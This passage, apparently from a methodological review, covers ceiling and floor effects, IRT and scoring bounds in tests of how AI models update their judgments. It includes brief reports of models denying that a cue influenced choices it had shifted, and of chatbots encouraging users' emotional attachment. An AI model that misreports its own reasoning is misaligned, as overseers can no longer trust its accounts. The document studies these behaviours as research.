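Choi also tested whether a bounded scale could separate strong respondents better than an unbounded one. The simulation kept the questions fixed and raised the average ability of the respondents until a quarter of them had perfect scores. Within the top fifth, Choi then correlated the estimated ranking with the true one:

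| Perfect scores | Rank correlation, unbounded scale | Rank correlation, bounded scale | Distinct estimates in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 | about 369 |
| 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 | 113 |
| 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 | about 43 |

Both scales lost about half of their rank correlation, and they never differed by more than 0.01. Respondents who answer every question correctly have identical data, so no statistical model can separate them. Likewise, if every rating in a judgment-update test is a seven, fitting a more sophisticated model won't fix the test.

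IRT can do worse than a raw score near the ceiling. Choi used each method to predict the expected share of correct answers for able respondents who had answered the full set of questions. The typical error was 0.054 for the raw share, 0.068 for the bounded model and 0.094 for the unbounded one. The models did worse because their priors pulled high estimates toward the average. But when respondents of average ability answered only 12 easy questions, the raw share predicted their performance on the full set with an error of 0.24, compared with about 0.10 for both models. IRT is therefore most useful when respondents answer different questions, such as when a tester chooses questions to suit each AI model.

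### Choosing items to suit each model

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this approach on ability benchmarks. They fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on each of six benchmarks. They evaluated six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during training, giving 2,802 combinations of training point and benchmark. After each answer, their method updates the estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that provides the most information at that estimate.

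They compared it with two simpler methods, both of which choose questions at random. One reports plain accuracy and the other an IRT estimate of ability:

| Questions | Method | Rank error | Fluctuation | Agreement with training order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random, IRT | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Adaptive, IRT | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 500 | Random, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
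| 500 | Random, IRT | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Adaptive, IRT | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

Rank error is the distance between a model's predicted and actual rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score jumps between neighboring training points. The last column shows how steadily the score rises or falls over training. IRT scoring reduces rank error more than adaptive choice does, but adaptive choice accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation.

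The method also revealed progress near a ceiling. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 randomly chosen questions from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, showed no consistent rise, but the adaptive estimate kept improving. This is consistent with Choi's result, because HellaSwag still contained questions hard enough to be informative, and the adaptive method selected them. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly. The fitted statistical model assigns them all the same maximum difficulty, so it cannot rank them for a stronger model.

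In a judgment-update test, a similar procedure could pick cases near each model's threshold. But unlike an ability benchmark, which measures only a level, this test measures a response to added facts. If one model gets cases about traffic offenses and another gets cases about fraud, the added facts may differ in strength, which may make the shifts differ too. The tester can avoid this by adding the same kind of fact, such as an injury of fixed severity, to a series of acts that range from trivial to serious but are otherwise similar. The samples used to choose cases should also be separate from those used to score the change, for the same reason as when setting aside infeasible items.

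### What Rasch models show about AI raters

Researchers can also use IRT to check whether a single position describes a model's judgments well. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this with hate speech. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten questions, which ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. One set had 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, and a larger set had 5,990.

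They fitted a version of the Rasch model that accounts for the rater's severity. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one answer category over the one below it equal the comment's hatefulness minus the sum of the question's difficulty, the rater's severity and a threshold for that step. A severe rater here is one who demands more before calling a comment hateful. All nine AI models were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily.

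A scale built only from the AI models' ratings ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the models' severity varied by question. In 30 of 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, and most were more reluctant than expected to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and targeted group, severity also depended on the group.

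A model's overall severity is therefore a poor predictor of its baseline on a particular case, so anyone running a judgment-update test still has to measure each baseline directly.

The rating scale also worked badly on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, where the thresholds between neighboring categories were out of order. When two neighboring thresholds are reversed, the category between them is never the most likely answer, whatever the comment. Yet the models agreed well with one another about violence (0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect), so high agreement is not evidence that a scale can detect small shifts. This problem would not show up in the same way in the graded response model, because its thresholds are in order by definition.

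Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the ten questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, this divided the odds of choosing a higher category over the one below it by 1.84, a shift of 0.61 on the latent scale. In a judgment-update test, a shift of that size could easily be mistaken for the effect of a new fact, so the questions and their order must stay the same before and after the fact. The four models with a significant order effect scored lowest of the nine on a general index of ability. The study took only one sample per comment, so it could not measure random variation between a model's answers.

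### Limits of IRT in judgment-update tests

Item information applies to AI models fairly easily, because repeated samples show whether a model's answers vary. A full IRT model is harder to justify, mainly because there are usually few AI models to compare. Hofmann and colleagues used 102, and Land and Bikel used 114. A test of ten models would estimate each case's threshold and discrimination from only ten respondents. More samples per model would measure those ten more precisely but would not show how other models respond to the case.

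A tester with data from only one model cannot separate θ from *b*, because adding the same number to both leaves every prediction unchanged. The tester can learn how far the model is from each threshold, which is enough to choose cases, but cannot tell whether the model is harsh or the acts are serious.

Estimates also depend on which respondents the tester includes. Choi placed the same 200 simulated people in groups of increasing ability and refitted the model each time. The 200 people's estimated positions on the unbounded scale moved by 71% of the spread of scores between the weakest and strongest groups, although their true abilities had not changed. So if a tester adds newer models to a comparison without keeping the old item parameters fixed, the old models may appear to have shifted.

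Standard item response models also assume that answers are independent once the respondent's position and the item's parameters are known. Answers about several facts added to the same driving case violate this assumption if the AI model's reading of the case affects them all. Asking for both ratings in one conversation violates it too. AI models can also be near copies of one another. Land and Bikel selected their models so that no two models' patterns of correct and incorrect answers correlated at 0.8 or above.

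The most serious objection is that a model's judgments may not reflect a single trait. A model might be strict about dishonesty and lenient about risk, and its factual judgments depend on what it knows about each subject. Even for ability benchmarks, Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fitted one scale to all six, so they fitted each separately. Fischer's relaxed version doesn't assume a single trait, but it does assume that the items it pools all shift by the same amount. A tester who uses it should estimate separate shifts for different kinds of fact, such as injuries, intentions and consent, and pool them only if the estimates are similar.

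## Comparing models without mistaking scale limits for differences

In the earlier Tobit example, a one-point rise in the latent mean raised the recorded average by 0.68 points when that mean started at 6, but by only 0.32 when it started at 7, the top of the scale. If one model started at 6 and another at 7, their recorded changes would differ by about 0.37 points (calculated before rounding), even though the models responded equally.

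Statisticians call this pattern an interaction because the apparent effect of the fact depends on which model receives it. Subtracting one group's change from another's gives what economists call a difference-in-differences.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

In 1978 the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus distinguished interactions that depend on the choice of scale from those that do not. A change of scale here means any conversion that preserves the order of values, such as taking log-odds. If two models move in the same direction and the one that started higher also ends higher, some conversion makes their changes equal. If they move in opposite directions, or the one that started lower ends higher, no conversion makes their changes equal.

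| Model A's average | Model B's average | Can a change of scale remove the interaction? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.92 to 6.60 | 6.60 to 6.92 | Yes, by stretching the top of the scale |
| 3 to 5 | 4 to 4.5 | No, because A's change includes all of B's |
| 4 to 5 | 5 to 4.5 | No, because the models move in opposite directions |

An interaction that rescaling could remove may still be real. To judge it, a tester can ignore any part of the scale that both changes cover and compare what is left. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), for instance, accuracy rises from 17% to 62% on the easy tier of a benchmark but only from 57% to 66% on real data. Both changes include the range from 57% to 62%. To remove the interaction, a new scale would have to make the four points from 62% to 66% count as much as the forty from 17% to 57%, which is hard to believe.

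The researchers also recalculated the difference in percentage points, in log-odds and as normalized gain, which is the share of remaining errors removed. It was positive on all three scales in each of eight repeated runs. The direction of the result is much more reliable than its size, because the share of the benchmark improvement that failed to carry over to real data was 78.5% in percentage points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% in normalized gain.

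Loftus's distinction can fail when the models' answers are not equally noisy. Suppose the scale stops at 7. Model A's latent judgment hardly varies and rises from 6.5 to 7.5, so its recorded average rises from 6.5 to 7. Model B's latent judgments have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean rises from 7 to 8, so its recorded average rises from 6.60 to 6.92. Both latent means rose by one point, but Model A's recorded average started below Model B's and ended above it, and no single change of scale can remove that crossover. A tester should therefore compare how much each model's repeated answers vary before treating a crossover as proof of a real difference.

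### Does moral sensitivity depend on the baseline?

Sauter and Schirmer compared averages to find that models with low baselines shifted about as much as others. For each of the 22 models, they took the average probability of breaking the moral rule before and after an alteration, then fitted a straight line through the 22 pairs. If every model shifts by the same amount, the line has a slope of 1. The slope's 95% confidence interval included 1 for all three kinds of alteration.

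The last column shows what the slopes imply for a model with a baseline of 0.50 compared with one at 0.30:

| Alteration | Slope | 95% interval | Difference in shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule made explicit | 1.07 | 0.86 to 1.28 | +1.4 (−2.8 to +5.6) |
| Vivid description of suffering | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.02 | −2.6 (−5.6 to +0.4) |
| Strangers replaced by family or friends | 0.89 | 0.74 to 1.04 | −2.2 (−5.2 to +0.8) |

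Typical shifts are 5 to 15 points, so a difference of five points would matter. The test makes a very strong dependence on the baseline unlikely, but it does not rule out a weaker one.

Models with the same average baseline can also differ widely on single dilemmas. Suppose Model F's probability of breaking the rule is 0.30 on every dilemma, while Model G's is 0.01 on 70% of them and 0.99 on the rest, which also averages about 0.30. If an alteration doubles the odds of breaking the rule on every dilemma, Model F's average probability rises by 16 percentage points and Model G's by 0.8. Converting the averages to log-odds doesn't fix this, because Model G's shift would come out as 0.04 instead of the true 0.69. The tester has to model each dilemma separately.

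Real models resemble Model G more than Model F. Sauter and Schirmer report that most models' probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, especially in newer and larger models. In the proprietary models, 5.8% of dilemmas had a baseline between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 14.1% in the open ones.

This clustering could help explain why newer proprietary models seem less sensitive, since a baseline near zero can easily mask shifts. GPT-5.1 shifted by 4 to 5 points depending on the alteration, while the average for OpenAI's models was 7 to 10.

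Other results suggest that clustering is only part of the explanation. The two largest open models, both from DeepSeek, had only 6.5% of their baselines near the middle, yet they shifted by 9 to 12 points. Proprietary models as a group also shifted more than open ones when the alteration involved suffering or personal ties, despite their lower baselines. They shifted less only when the alteration spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule.

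The published averages cannot show how much of the decline in newer proprietary models is due to the floor effect. A logistic regression with a separate baseline for every model and dilemma would be a better test. Sauter and Schirmer used a similar regression for their human survey. But a dilemma would add almost no information to this regression if a model never broke the rule in 60 answers before the alteration or 60 after it.

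The scoring can also hide ceiling and floor effects in two ways. The 60 answers combine three wordings and two orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option gets a probability of 0.5 and appears to have ample room to move, even though its answer is fixed in each version of the prompt. Sauter and Schirmer also record 0.5 for any wording to which a model gives no valid answer. Most models had low rates of invalid answers and refusals, but a tester should still check the room to move separately for each version.

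Scale limits can also exaggerate the difference between models and people. Sauter and Schirmer observe that people barely changed their minds on settled dilemmas, where their preferences were already near the ceiling. Models often started from more cautious baselines and shifted a lot. They interpret this contrast as a sign that models overreact. But people near the ceiling had little room to move, so the same pattern could appear if both groups were equally responsive. The estimates of human shifts on single dilemmas are also imprecise. If the 132 participants divided evenly among the four versions, the difference between any two versions has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points.

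### Checking whether a ceiling produced the result

The ceiling check in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* is more direct. Eight AI judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving a low score from an earlier evaluation. The note was random and should have made no difference, but it lowered scores by about 0.25 points on average.

To test whether this happened only near the ceiling, the researchers calculated one shift for each of the 160 combinations of judge and text. The fall in scores was 0.21 points smaller for each point the baseline was below the maximum (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). After adjusting for the judge and the type of text, the estimate was 0.30, but its interval included zero. Away from the maximum, 60 combinations had an average baseline of at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of these, and the average change across all 60 was a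 fall of 0.23 points.

This is good evidence that judges react to the note even when they start away from the ceiling, but weaker evidence about which judge reacts most, because different judges contributed different texts to the 60.

The study also shows that a pass mark can distort comparisons between models as much as an endpoint can. The researchers counted a score of 4 or more as an acceptance. Three judges lowered their scores by similar amounts, but their acceptance rates fell by very different ones:

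| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |

When scores drop, the number of verdicts that change from pass to fail depends on how many scores were just above the pass mark. Flip rates in a judgment-update test have the same weakness, since they depend on how many of a model's initial judgments were close to the point where the verdict changes.

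### A floor that depends on the judge

An AI judge that scores the answers can also determine where the floor is. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. Another AI played a user who, in some conversations, grew steadily more attached or dependent. Two judges scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0 to 3, where 0 means the reply maintains a boundary, 1 means it is neutral, and 3 means it actively encourages attachment. The researchers compared conversations under pressure with control conversations for eight chatbots and three kinds of pressure, making 24 comparisons.

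| | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average score in control conversations | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Significant increases under pressure | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Decreases under pressure | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Highest chatbot average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |

The two judges disagreed about whether the effect was significant in 10 of the 24 comparisons and about its direction in seven, even though their scores for whole conversations had a rank correlation of 0.80. Most of that agreement came from large differences between chatbots. Among conversations with the same chatbot, the correlation averaged only 0.47, and it was lowest where the scores varied least.

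Singh and colleagues call this a floor effect. GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0, so the control conversations started higher and left less room for a difference. That explains the smaller increases, but merging the lowest scores would usually shrink a difference without reversing it. The wording of the scale may explain some of the reversals. An ordinary reply in a control conversation has no boundary to maintain, so a judge might call it neutral and give it a 1, while a chatbot that firmly refuses an attached user would score 0. Pressure would then appear to improve the chatbot's behavior.

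The drop in the ratio from 7.1 to 2.4 in the last row also exaggerates the disagreement between the judges, because adding half a point to every score would alone reduce the ratio from 7.1 to 2.3. Ratios of average scores mean little when the zero point depends on the judge. Both judges ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, and Singh and colleagues treat this order as their reliable finding.

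Scale limits do not explain every weak result near an end of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not encourage dependency more under pressure, although its baseline of 0.50 on a scale that ends at 3 left 2.5 points of room. This conflicts with Singh and colleagues' suggestion that a high baseline left the model little headroom.

### Rounding in the middle of the scale

Rounding can create false differences between models even far from either end of the scale. Suppose two models have latent judgments of 5.2 and 5.4 on a 1-to-7 scale, and both round to 5. A new fact raises each by 0.2 points. The first model still answers 5, while the second, now at 5.6, answers 6, so the recorded changes are 0 and 1.

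*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often scale limits cause false alarms in a statistical test. The study examined whether AI models treat people with a combination of two identities differently from what the separate effects of those identities predict. To check their method, the researchers built artificial data from real models' answers in which the effects added up, then looked for interactions in 738 combinations. They designed the test to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of datasets.

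With unrounded answers, the test flagged at least one combination in 5% to 9% of datasets, depending on how the researchers summarized the answers. When they rounded the answers to a questionnaire's four or five categories, this rose to 40% of 150 datasets, or 20% if they didn't count combinations where rounding had created a detectable interaction. The other published methods they tried did worse, with at least one false alarm in 73% to 100% of datasets even with the same exclusion.

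A control experiment showed that rounding caused the extra false alarms. When Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded noise but restored the additive averages, the false-alarm rate returned to between 3.0% and 6.5%. Almost every combination departed slightly from additivity after rounding, but only about three per dataset departed enough for the test to detect. The researchers recommend confirming any single finding with a model designed for ordered categories.

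Repeated sampling also helps if the latent judgment varies between samples. If it varies with a standard deviation of half a step, the average of many rounded answers is within a hundredth of a step of the latent mean, except near the endpoints. At temperature 0, a model may give the same rounded answer every time, in which case more samples will not help.

### Choosing comparable items

The simplest remedy is to compare models only on items where each of them has room for the largest shift the tester expects. This removes most of the distortion without a statistical model of the hidden judgments, but it can leave few items. If each of eight models has enough room on 60% of the items, and their baselines are unrelated, only 1.7% of the items suit all eight. More items remain if the models tend to agree. In the first section's invented example, no item has enough room for Model B, so the comparison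 can't be made this way.

Selecting items this way also changes what the test measures, because it leaves only cases that no model judges very harshly. A model that updates well on those cases may not do so on serious offenses. The tester should report how many items were left and what kinds of cases were dropped.

Matching on the baseline keeps more items. For each item that Model A rates near 5 at baseline, the tester finds one that Model B also rates near 5, so that both have the same headroom. But the matched items may involve different cases, and the facts added to them may differ in strength. Matching also fails at the endpoints, where two models can give the same rating even though their underlying judgments differ.

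Noise also distorts the comparison, because regression to the mean moves the two models' matched answers in opposite directions. Suppose the models' true baselines average 4 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, and noise adds a standard deviation of 0.5. Items recorded at exactly 5 then have true baselines averaging 4.8 for the first model and 5.2 for the second. Even if neither model responds to the new facts, their second answers will differ by 0.4 points on average. As before, a fresh set of baseline samples removes this error.

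### Difference-in-differences for ordered answers

Statistical models can make the comparison on the latent scale without dropping any items. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (Yamauchi, 2019) develops such a method for surveys in which some people experience an event and others do not. The method uses the change in the unaffected group to predict how the affected group would have answered without the event.

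A tester can adapt the method to ask whether two models updated equally, by using Model A's change to predict Model B's second answers:

1. Fit a latent distribution, such as a normal curve, to Model A's baselines, and estimate the cutoffs between neighboring ratings.
2. Keep those cutoffs and estimate the mean and standard deviation of Model A's second answers and Model B's baselines.
3. Predict Model B's second mean as μ_B + (σ_B/σ_A) × (Model A's change in mean), where μ_B is Model B's baseline mean and σ_A and σ_B are the two models' baseline standard deviations. Multiply σ_B by the same factor as Model A's standard deviation changed.
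4. Use the cutoffs to convert this prediction into the expected share of each rating, and compare it with Model B's actual answers.

Suppose the share of Model A's answers at 7, the top of the scale, rises from 31% to 69%, while Model B's share starts at 84%. If the spread of the latent judgments is constant, Model A's latent mean rose by one standard deviation, and an equal rise would take Model B to 98%. The tester should therefore compare Model B's actual share with 98%. Ordinary difference-in-differences would add Model A's 38-point rise to Model B's 84% and predict an impossible 122%.

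This method requires at least three answer categories and an assumption about the shape of the latent distribution. Yamauchi offers a version that estimates the shape, but it needs more data and additional information about each respondent. The formula in step 3 also defines an equal response in standard deviations, not points. If Model B's latent judgments are half as spread out as Model A's, its mean has to move only half as many points to count as an equal response. The formula therefore does not suit a tester who thinks equal updating means moving an equal number of points. The shared cutoffs also cause difficulty when the models use different numbers of ratings.

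In surveys, researchers can check whether both groups were changing in the same way before the event, but this check can be imprecise even in a national survey. Yamauchi applied the method to a dispute about whether mass shootings near people's homes change their views on gun control, and found no clear effect in a panel of 16,553 Americans. The estimated effects were only a few percentage points, but a check on earlier survey waves could only limit the possible bias to about 10 or 14 points, depending on the distance used to define "near". A judgment-update test has no obvious equivalent of those earlier waves. Repeating the question without a new fact helps little, since neither model should change its judgment.

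Simpler methods may be enough for some tests. *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* (Hole and Ratcliffe, 2025) proposes an estimator for ordered answers, designed to be easy to use. For yes-or-no answers and proportions, *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (2025) recommends logistic regression, which compares changes in log-odds. This method suits choice probabilities like those in the moral dilemmas, as long as each item has its own baseline in the regression.

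## Scoring and reporting items that cannot move

On an infeasible item, an unchanged answer could come from a model that updated correctly or from one that didn't update at all, so the tester has to decide how to score it.

An infeasible item can still provide evidence against a model. A drop from 7 to 5 after an aggravating fact cannot be the result of correct updating, but it may be random variation, since an answer at the ceiling can only move down. Suppose a model gives a 7 in 95% of its answers to each of 40 infeasible items, whatever facts the tester adds. If the tester collects one new answer per item, about two will fall below 7 by chance. The probability of six or more is only about 1.4%, so six would be good evidence that the model moves the wrong way.

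The tester can find the chance rate by asking the original question again without a new fact. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, a study of moral choices such as which of two groups of people to save. They asked each question without a cue, with a short cue favoring one option, such as a statement of the user's preference, and with a matching cue favoring the other. The cues shifted the choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Repeating the question without a cue shifted them by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

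Shifts against the cue were common on two of the three benchmarks. They made up 17.7% of the statistically significant shifts in the choices about saving lives and 10.5% in a test of social stereotypes, compared with 0.2% in a set of everyday dilemmas. A model may have good reason to resist a cue that only reports someone's preference. That reason is weaker when the tester adds a fact and human annotators have agreed which way it should move the judgment.

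Asking a model whether it took a fact into account does not settle why its answer stayed the same. Blandfort and colleagues asked models about a sample of their choices. In 78% of the cases where a cue had significantly shifted choices in the wrong direction, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them.

### Three ways to score the same hundred items

Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 40 are infeasible for the model. It updates correctly on 45 of the other 60, and its answers to the infeasible items do not move. The model's score depends heavily on what the tester does with those 40 items. The table also shows two extreme models with the same infeasible items:

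| Model | Infeasible items dropped | Counted as failures | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly on 45 of 60 | 75% | 45% | 85% |
| Updates correctly on every fact | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Ignores every fact | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Dropping the infeasible items is the only rule that gives both extreme models the correct score. The other two rules make the score depend on a model's initial judgments. When infeasible items count as successes, a model that ignored every fact would score 90% if it started at the endpoint on 90 items instead of 40.

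Researchers have used all three rules. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which tests an AI system called Chiron that scores people's psychological characteristics, counts unmoved answers as failures. Across four versions, the researchers gradually replaced evidence that a person is low on a trait with evidence that the person is high on it. A step from one version to the next passes only if the score rises, so a score that reached the maximum at the third version would fail the last step. A second measure is less vulnerable to ceilings because it checks only whether the version with high-level evidence scores above the one with low-level evidence.

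*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, describes a test that adds "You are lame." to a tweet directed at an airline. The software fails if it then rates the tweet as more positive. This catches ratings that move in the wrong direction, but a program that ignores the added sentence always passes.

Medical researchers often drop patients whose starting scores leave too little room to improve. Hubel, Prüfer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of machine learning models for predicting rehabilitation non-response*, studied whether patients improved enough during rehabilitation after a knee replacement. They excluded a patient from the analysis of an outcome if even a perfect final score would not have counted as enough improvement.

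### Coverage and bounds

The 75% applies only to the 60 feasible items, so the tester should report it with its coverage, the share of items that could show an update. Here the coverage is 60%. To describe the whole test, the tester must also say something about the other 40 items.

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach to this kind of gap, called partial identification. Instead of guessing the missing results, the researcher calculates the lowest and highest values that the overall figure could take. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a hospital study, gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes, which sets every unseen outcome first to 0 and then to 1. For the 100 items, this gives

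lower bound = 0.75 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.40 = 0.45,

upper bound = 0.75 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.40 = 0.85.

Counting infeasible items as failures gives the lower bound on the model's success rate, and counting them as successes gives the upper bound. Either score is misleading alone, but together they show the range of rates consistent with the test results. A fair summary would be: "The model updated correctly on 75% of the items with room to move, which made up 60% of the test. Over all items, its rate is between 45% and 85%."

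The distance between the bounds equals the share of infeasible items, so adding more items of the same kind reduces sampling error but does not bring the bounds closer together. With 60 feasible items, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% runs from about 63% to 84%. With 6,000, the interval would be about one point either side, but the bounds would still be 45% and 85%.

The 75% rate holds for the whole test only if the model updates as often on infeasible items as on feasible ones. It may not, because infeasible items are those on which the model already holds an extreme judgment, and it may treat new facts differently there. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that when the chance of observing a result depends on the result itself, estimates from the observed part alone can be severely biased.

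The bounds also limit comparisons between models. Suppose a second model has only 30 feasible items and updates correctly on 27 of them. Its rate is 90%, but its bounds are 27% and 97%. That range contains the first model's range, so the data do not show which model updates correctly more often over the whole test. Comparing the models on items that are feasible for both would give a firmer answer, but about fewer items.

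So far, the calculation counts every unmoved answer on a feasible item as a real failure, although some of those items may be masked. If 6 of the 15 failures started at the opposite endpoint and stayed there, the tester should count them as undetermined, which raises the upper bound to 91%. A clear move in the wrong direction on an infeasible item is a failure, so 5 of these would lower an upper bound of 85% to 80%.

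Additional evidence can narrow the range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows how to use an imperfect measurement whose error rates are known within limits to put limits on how common something is. A tester could adapt this by asking which version of each case is worse. Suppose that on feasible items, the model picks the right version 95% of the time when its rating updated correctly and 40% of the time when it did not. On the infeasible items, it picks the right version 75% of the time. If *x* is the share of infeasible items on which it took the fact into account, then

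0.95*x* + 0.40(1 − *x*) = 0.75,

so *x* is about 0.64. That is about 25 of the 40 items and implies an overall rate of about 70%. The estimate assumes that the comparative question is equally informative on infeasible items. With only 40 of them, sampling error in the 75% also adds about 10 points of uncertainty in either direction.

### How dropping items changes the population

Dropping infeasible items changes which cases the score describes. Suppose the 100 items consist of 50 minor offenses and 50 serious crimes, and that most of the infeasible items are serious crimes:

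| | Minor offenses | Serious crimes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Infeasible items | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Correct updates on feasible items | 39 of 46 (85%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Bounds for all items | 78% to 86% | 12% to 84% | 45% to 85% |

Serious crimes make up half of the test but only 23% of the feasible items, so the 75% mostly reflects minor offenses. Weighting the rates for serious crimes and minor offenses equally, to match the full test, lowers the figure to 64%. This correction assumes that the model treats the 36 infeasible crimes like the 14 feasible ones, which is doubtful because the 36 probably include the worst crimes. The separate bounds, which don't depend on this assumption, show that the test measures updating fairly precisely for minor offenses but hardly at all for serious crimes.

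Hubel and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing excluded patients with the others. In one of their two datasets, the excluded patients were in slightly worse health. Scale limits exclude the healthiest patients, so they cannot explain this difference. The comparison probably also included patients the researchers had dropped for missing records. A tester should run this comparison separately for each reason for exclusion.

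The number of exclusions depends on how large a change has to be to count. On a quality-of-life index from 0 to 1, Hubel and colleagues first required an improvement of 0.03 and excluded 163 patients. When they raised it to 0.08, they excluded 517. They calculated both thresholds from the patients they used to build their prediction models, not the ones they used to test the models. Similarly, a tester can choose the threshold in a pilot study and apply it to new items.

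Excluding the impossible cases does not remove the whole ceiling effect. Among the remaining patients, those who started in better condition were still more likely to fall short of the required improvement. For a timed walking test, starting time alone predicted who would fall short almost as well as a model using all the admission data (0.769 compared with 0.771, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern, but patients with barely enough headroom must also finish with a nearly perfect score to count as improved.

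A stricter cutoff can leave more than the minimum room for improvement. The knee arthritis trial *Clinical and dGEMRIC Evaluation of Microfragmented Adipose Tissue Versus Hyaluronic Acid* required a 10-point improvement on a pain scale that ends at 100. It excluded patients who started above 85, although anyone who started at 90 or below could in theory have improved enough. A tester who leaves a similar margin gets a fairer score on the remaining items but lower coverage.

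### Reversing the fact or choosing a milder case

No scoring rule can recover an update that the scale could not record, so redesigning the item is often better. The simplest redesign is to use a fact that should move the rating in the opposite direction. If an injury cannot raise the rating of the driver who reads a text message, the fact that the message was an emergency alert may still lower it.

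Reversal assumes that a model that responds to mitigating facts also responds to aggravating ones. Blandfort and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. Even when a model had no clear preference, and so had about equal room to move in both directions, opposite cues differed significantly in strength in 44% of cases in the choices about saving lives and 39% in the stereotype test. In the choices about saving lives, the share of wrong-way moves was also 26.1% when cues opposed the model's existing preference, compared with 13.1% when they agreed with it. This matters for reversal because a reversed fact on an infeasible item always opposes the model's existing judgment.

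Reversal also fails if the latent judgment lies too far beyond the endpoint, because it only turns an infeasible item into a masked one. A stronger fact might work, but the tester cannot tell from the recorded answer how strong it must be.

Wang and Koch repeated their persuasion experiment with 17 factual questions whose correct answers lay at one end of the scale or the other. Qwen-3.7-Max gave no additional probability to the position argued for, however distant that position was. The arguments contained no new facts, so the model may have been right not to move. But its answers would also have stayed the same if its confidence had started beyond the end of the scale and had not fallen far enough to come back within it.

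A tester can also choose a less extreme base case. The driver might glance at a message in an empty parking lot, which the model might rate at 3 before it learns about the injury. Research on how people learn about causes supports this approach. *Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which people learn that one cause produces an outcome, then see the same outcome when a second cause is added. For example, one food might cause a rash, and adding another food might leave the rash unchanged. People can conclude that the second food has no effect only if the rash could have been worse. Participants were indeed more inclined to dismiss the second cause when the outcome was below its maximum.

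The dataset of strengthening and weakening facts described earlier also starts from moderate cases. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) explains that the premise in these cases neither establishes nor contradicts the hypothesis, so a new fact can make the hypothesis more or less likely. A case that people consider neutral may still be extreme for a particular model, so the tester has to measure that model's baseline.

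A milder case helps only if the model would treat the new fact the same way in both cases. For example, an injury might seem like bad luck in an empty parking lot but like the predictable result of recklessness in traffic. A comparative question keeps the original case but assumes that the model's choice between two versions reflects how its ratings would change if the scale left room.

### Adding the same opposing fact to both versions

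A further option keeps the original case and adds the same opposing fact to both versions. The opposing fact moves the judgment away from the endpoint, so that the effect of the target fact, the one the tester wants to study, becomes visible. The calculation is simple for a model that follows Bayes' rule and starts at a probability of 0.99:

1. The baseline has odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of 4.60.
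2. An opposing fact worth −3 lowers the log-odds to 1.60, a probability of 0.83.
3. A target fact with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds 1.39, which gives log-odds of 2.98 (before rounding) and a probability of 0.95.

The target fact now raises the probability by 12 percentage points. Without the opposing fact, the probability would have risen from 0.99 to 0.9975, or three-quarters of a point. If the tester estimates these probabilities from yes-or-no answers, the original design needs about 17 times as many samples to detect the change equally reliably.

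The strength of the opposing fact matters:

| Opposing fact, in log-odds | Without the target fact | With the target fact | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.9975 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 0.973 | 0.993 | 2.0 |
| −3 | 0.831 | 0.952 | 12.0 |
| −5 | 0.400 | 0.727 | 32.7 |
| −8 | 0.032 | 0.117 | 8.5 |

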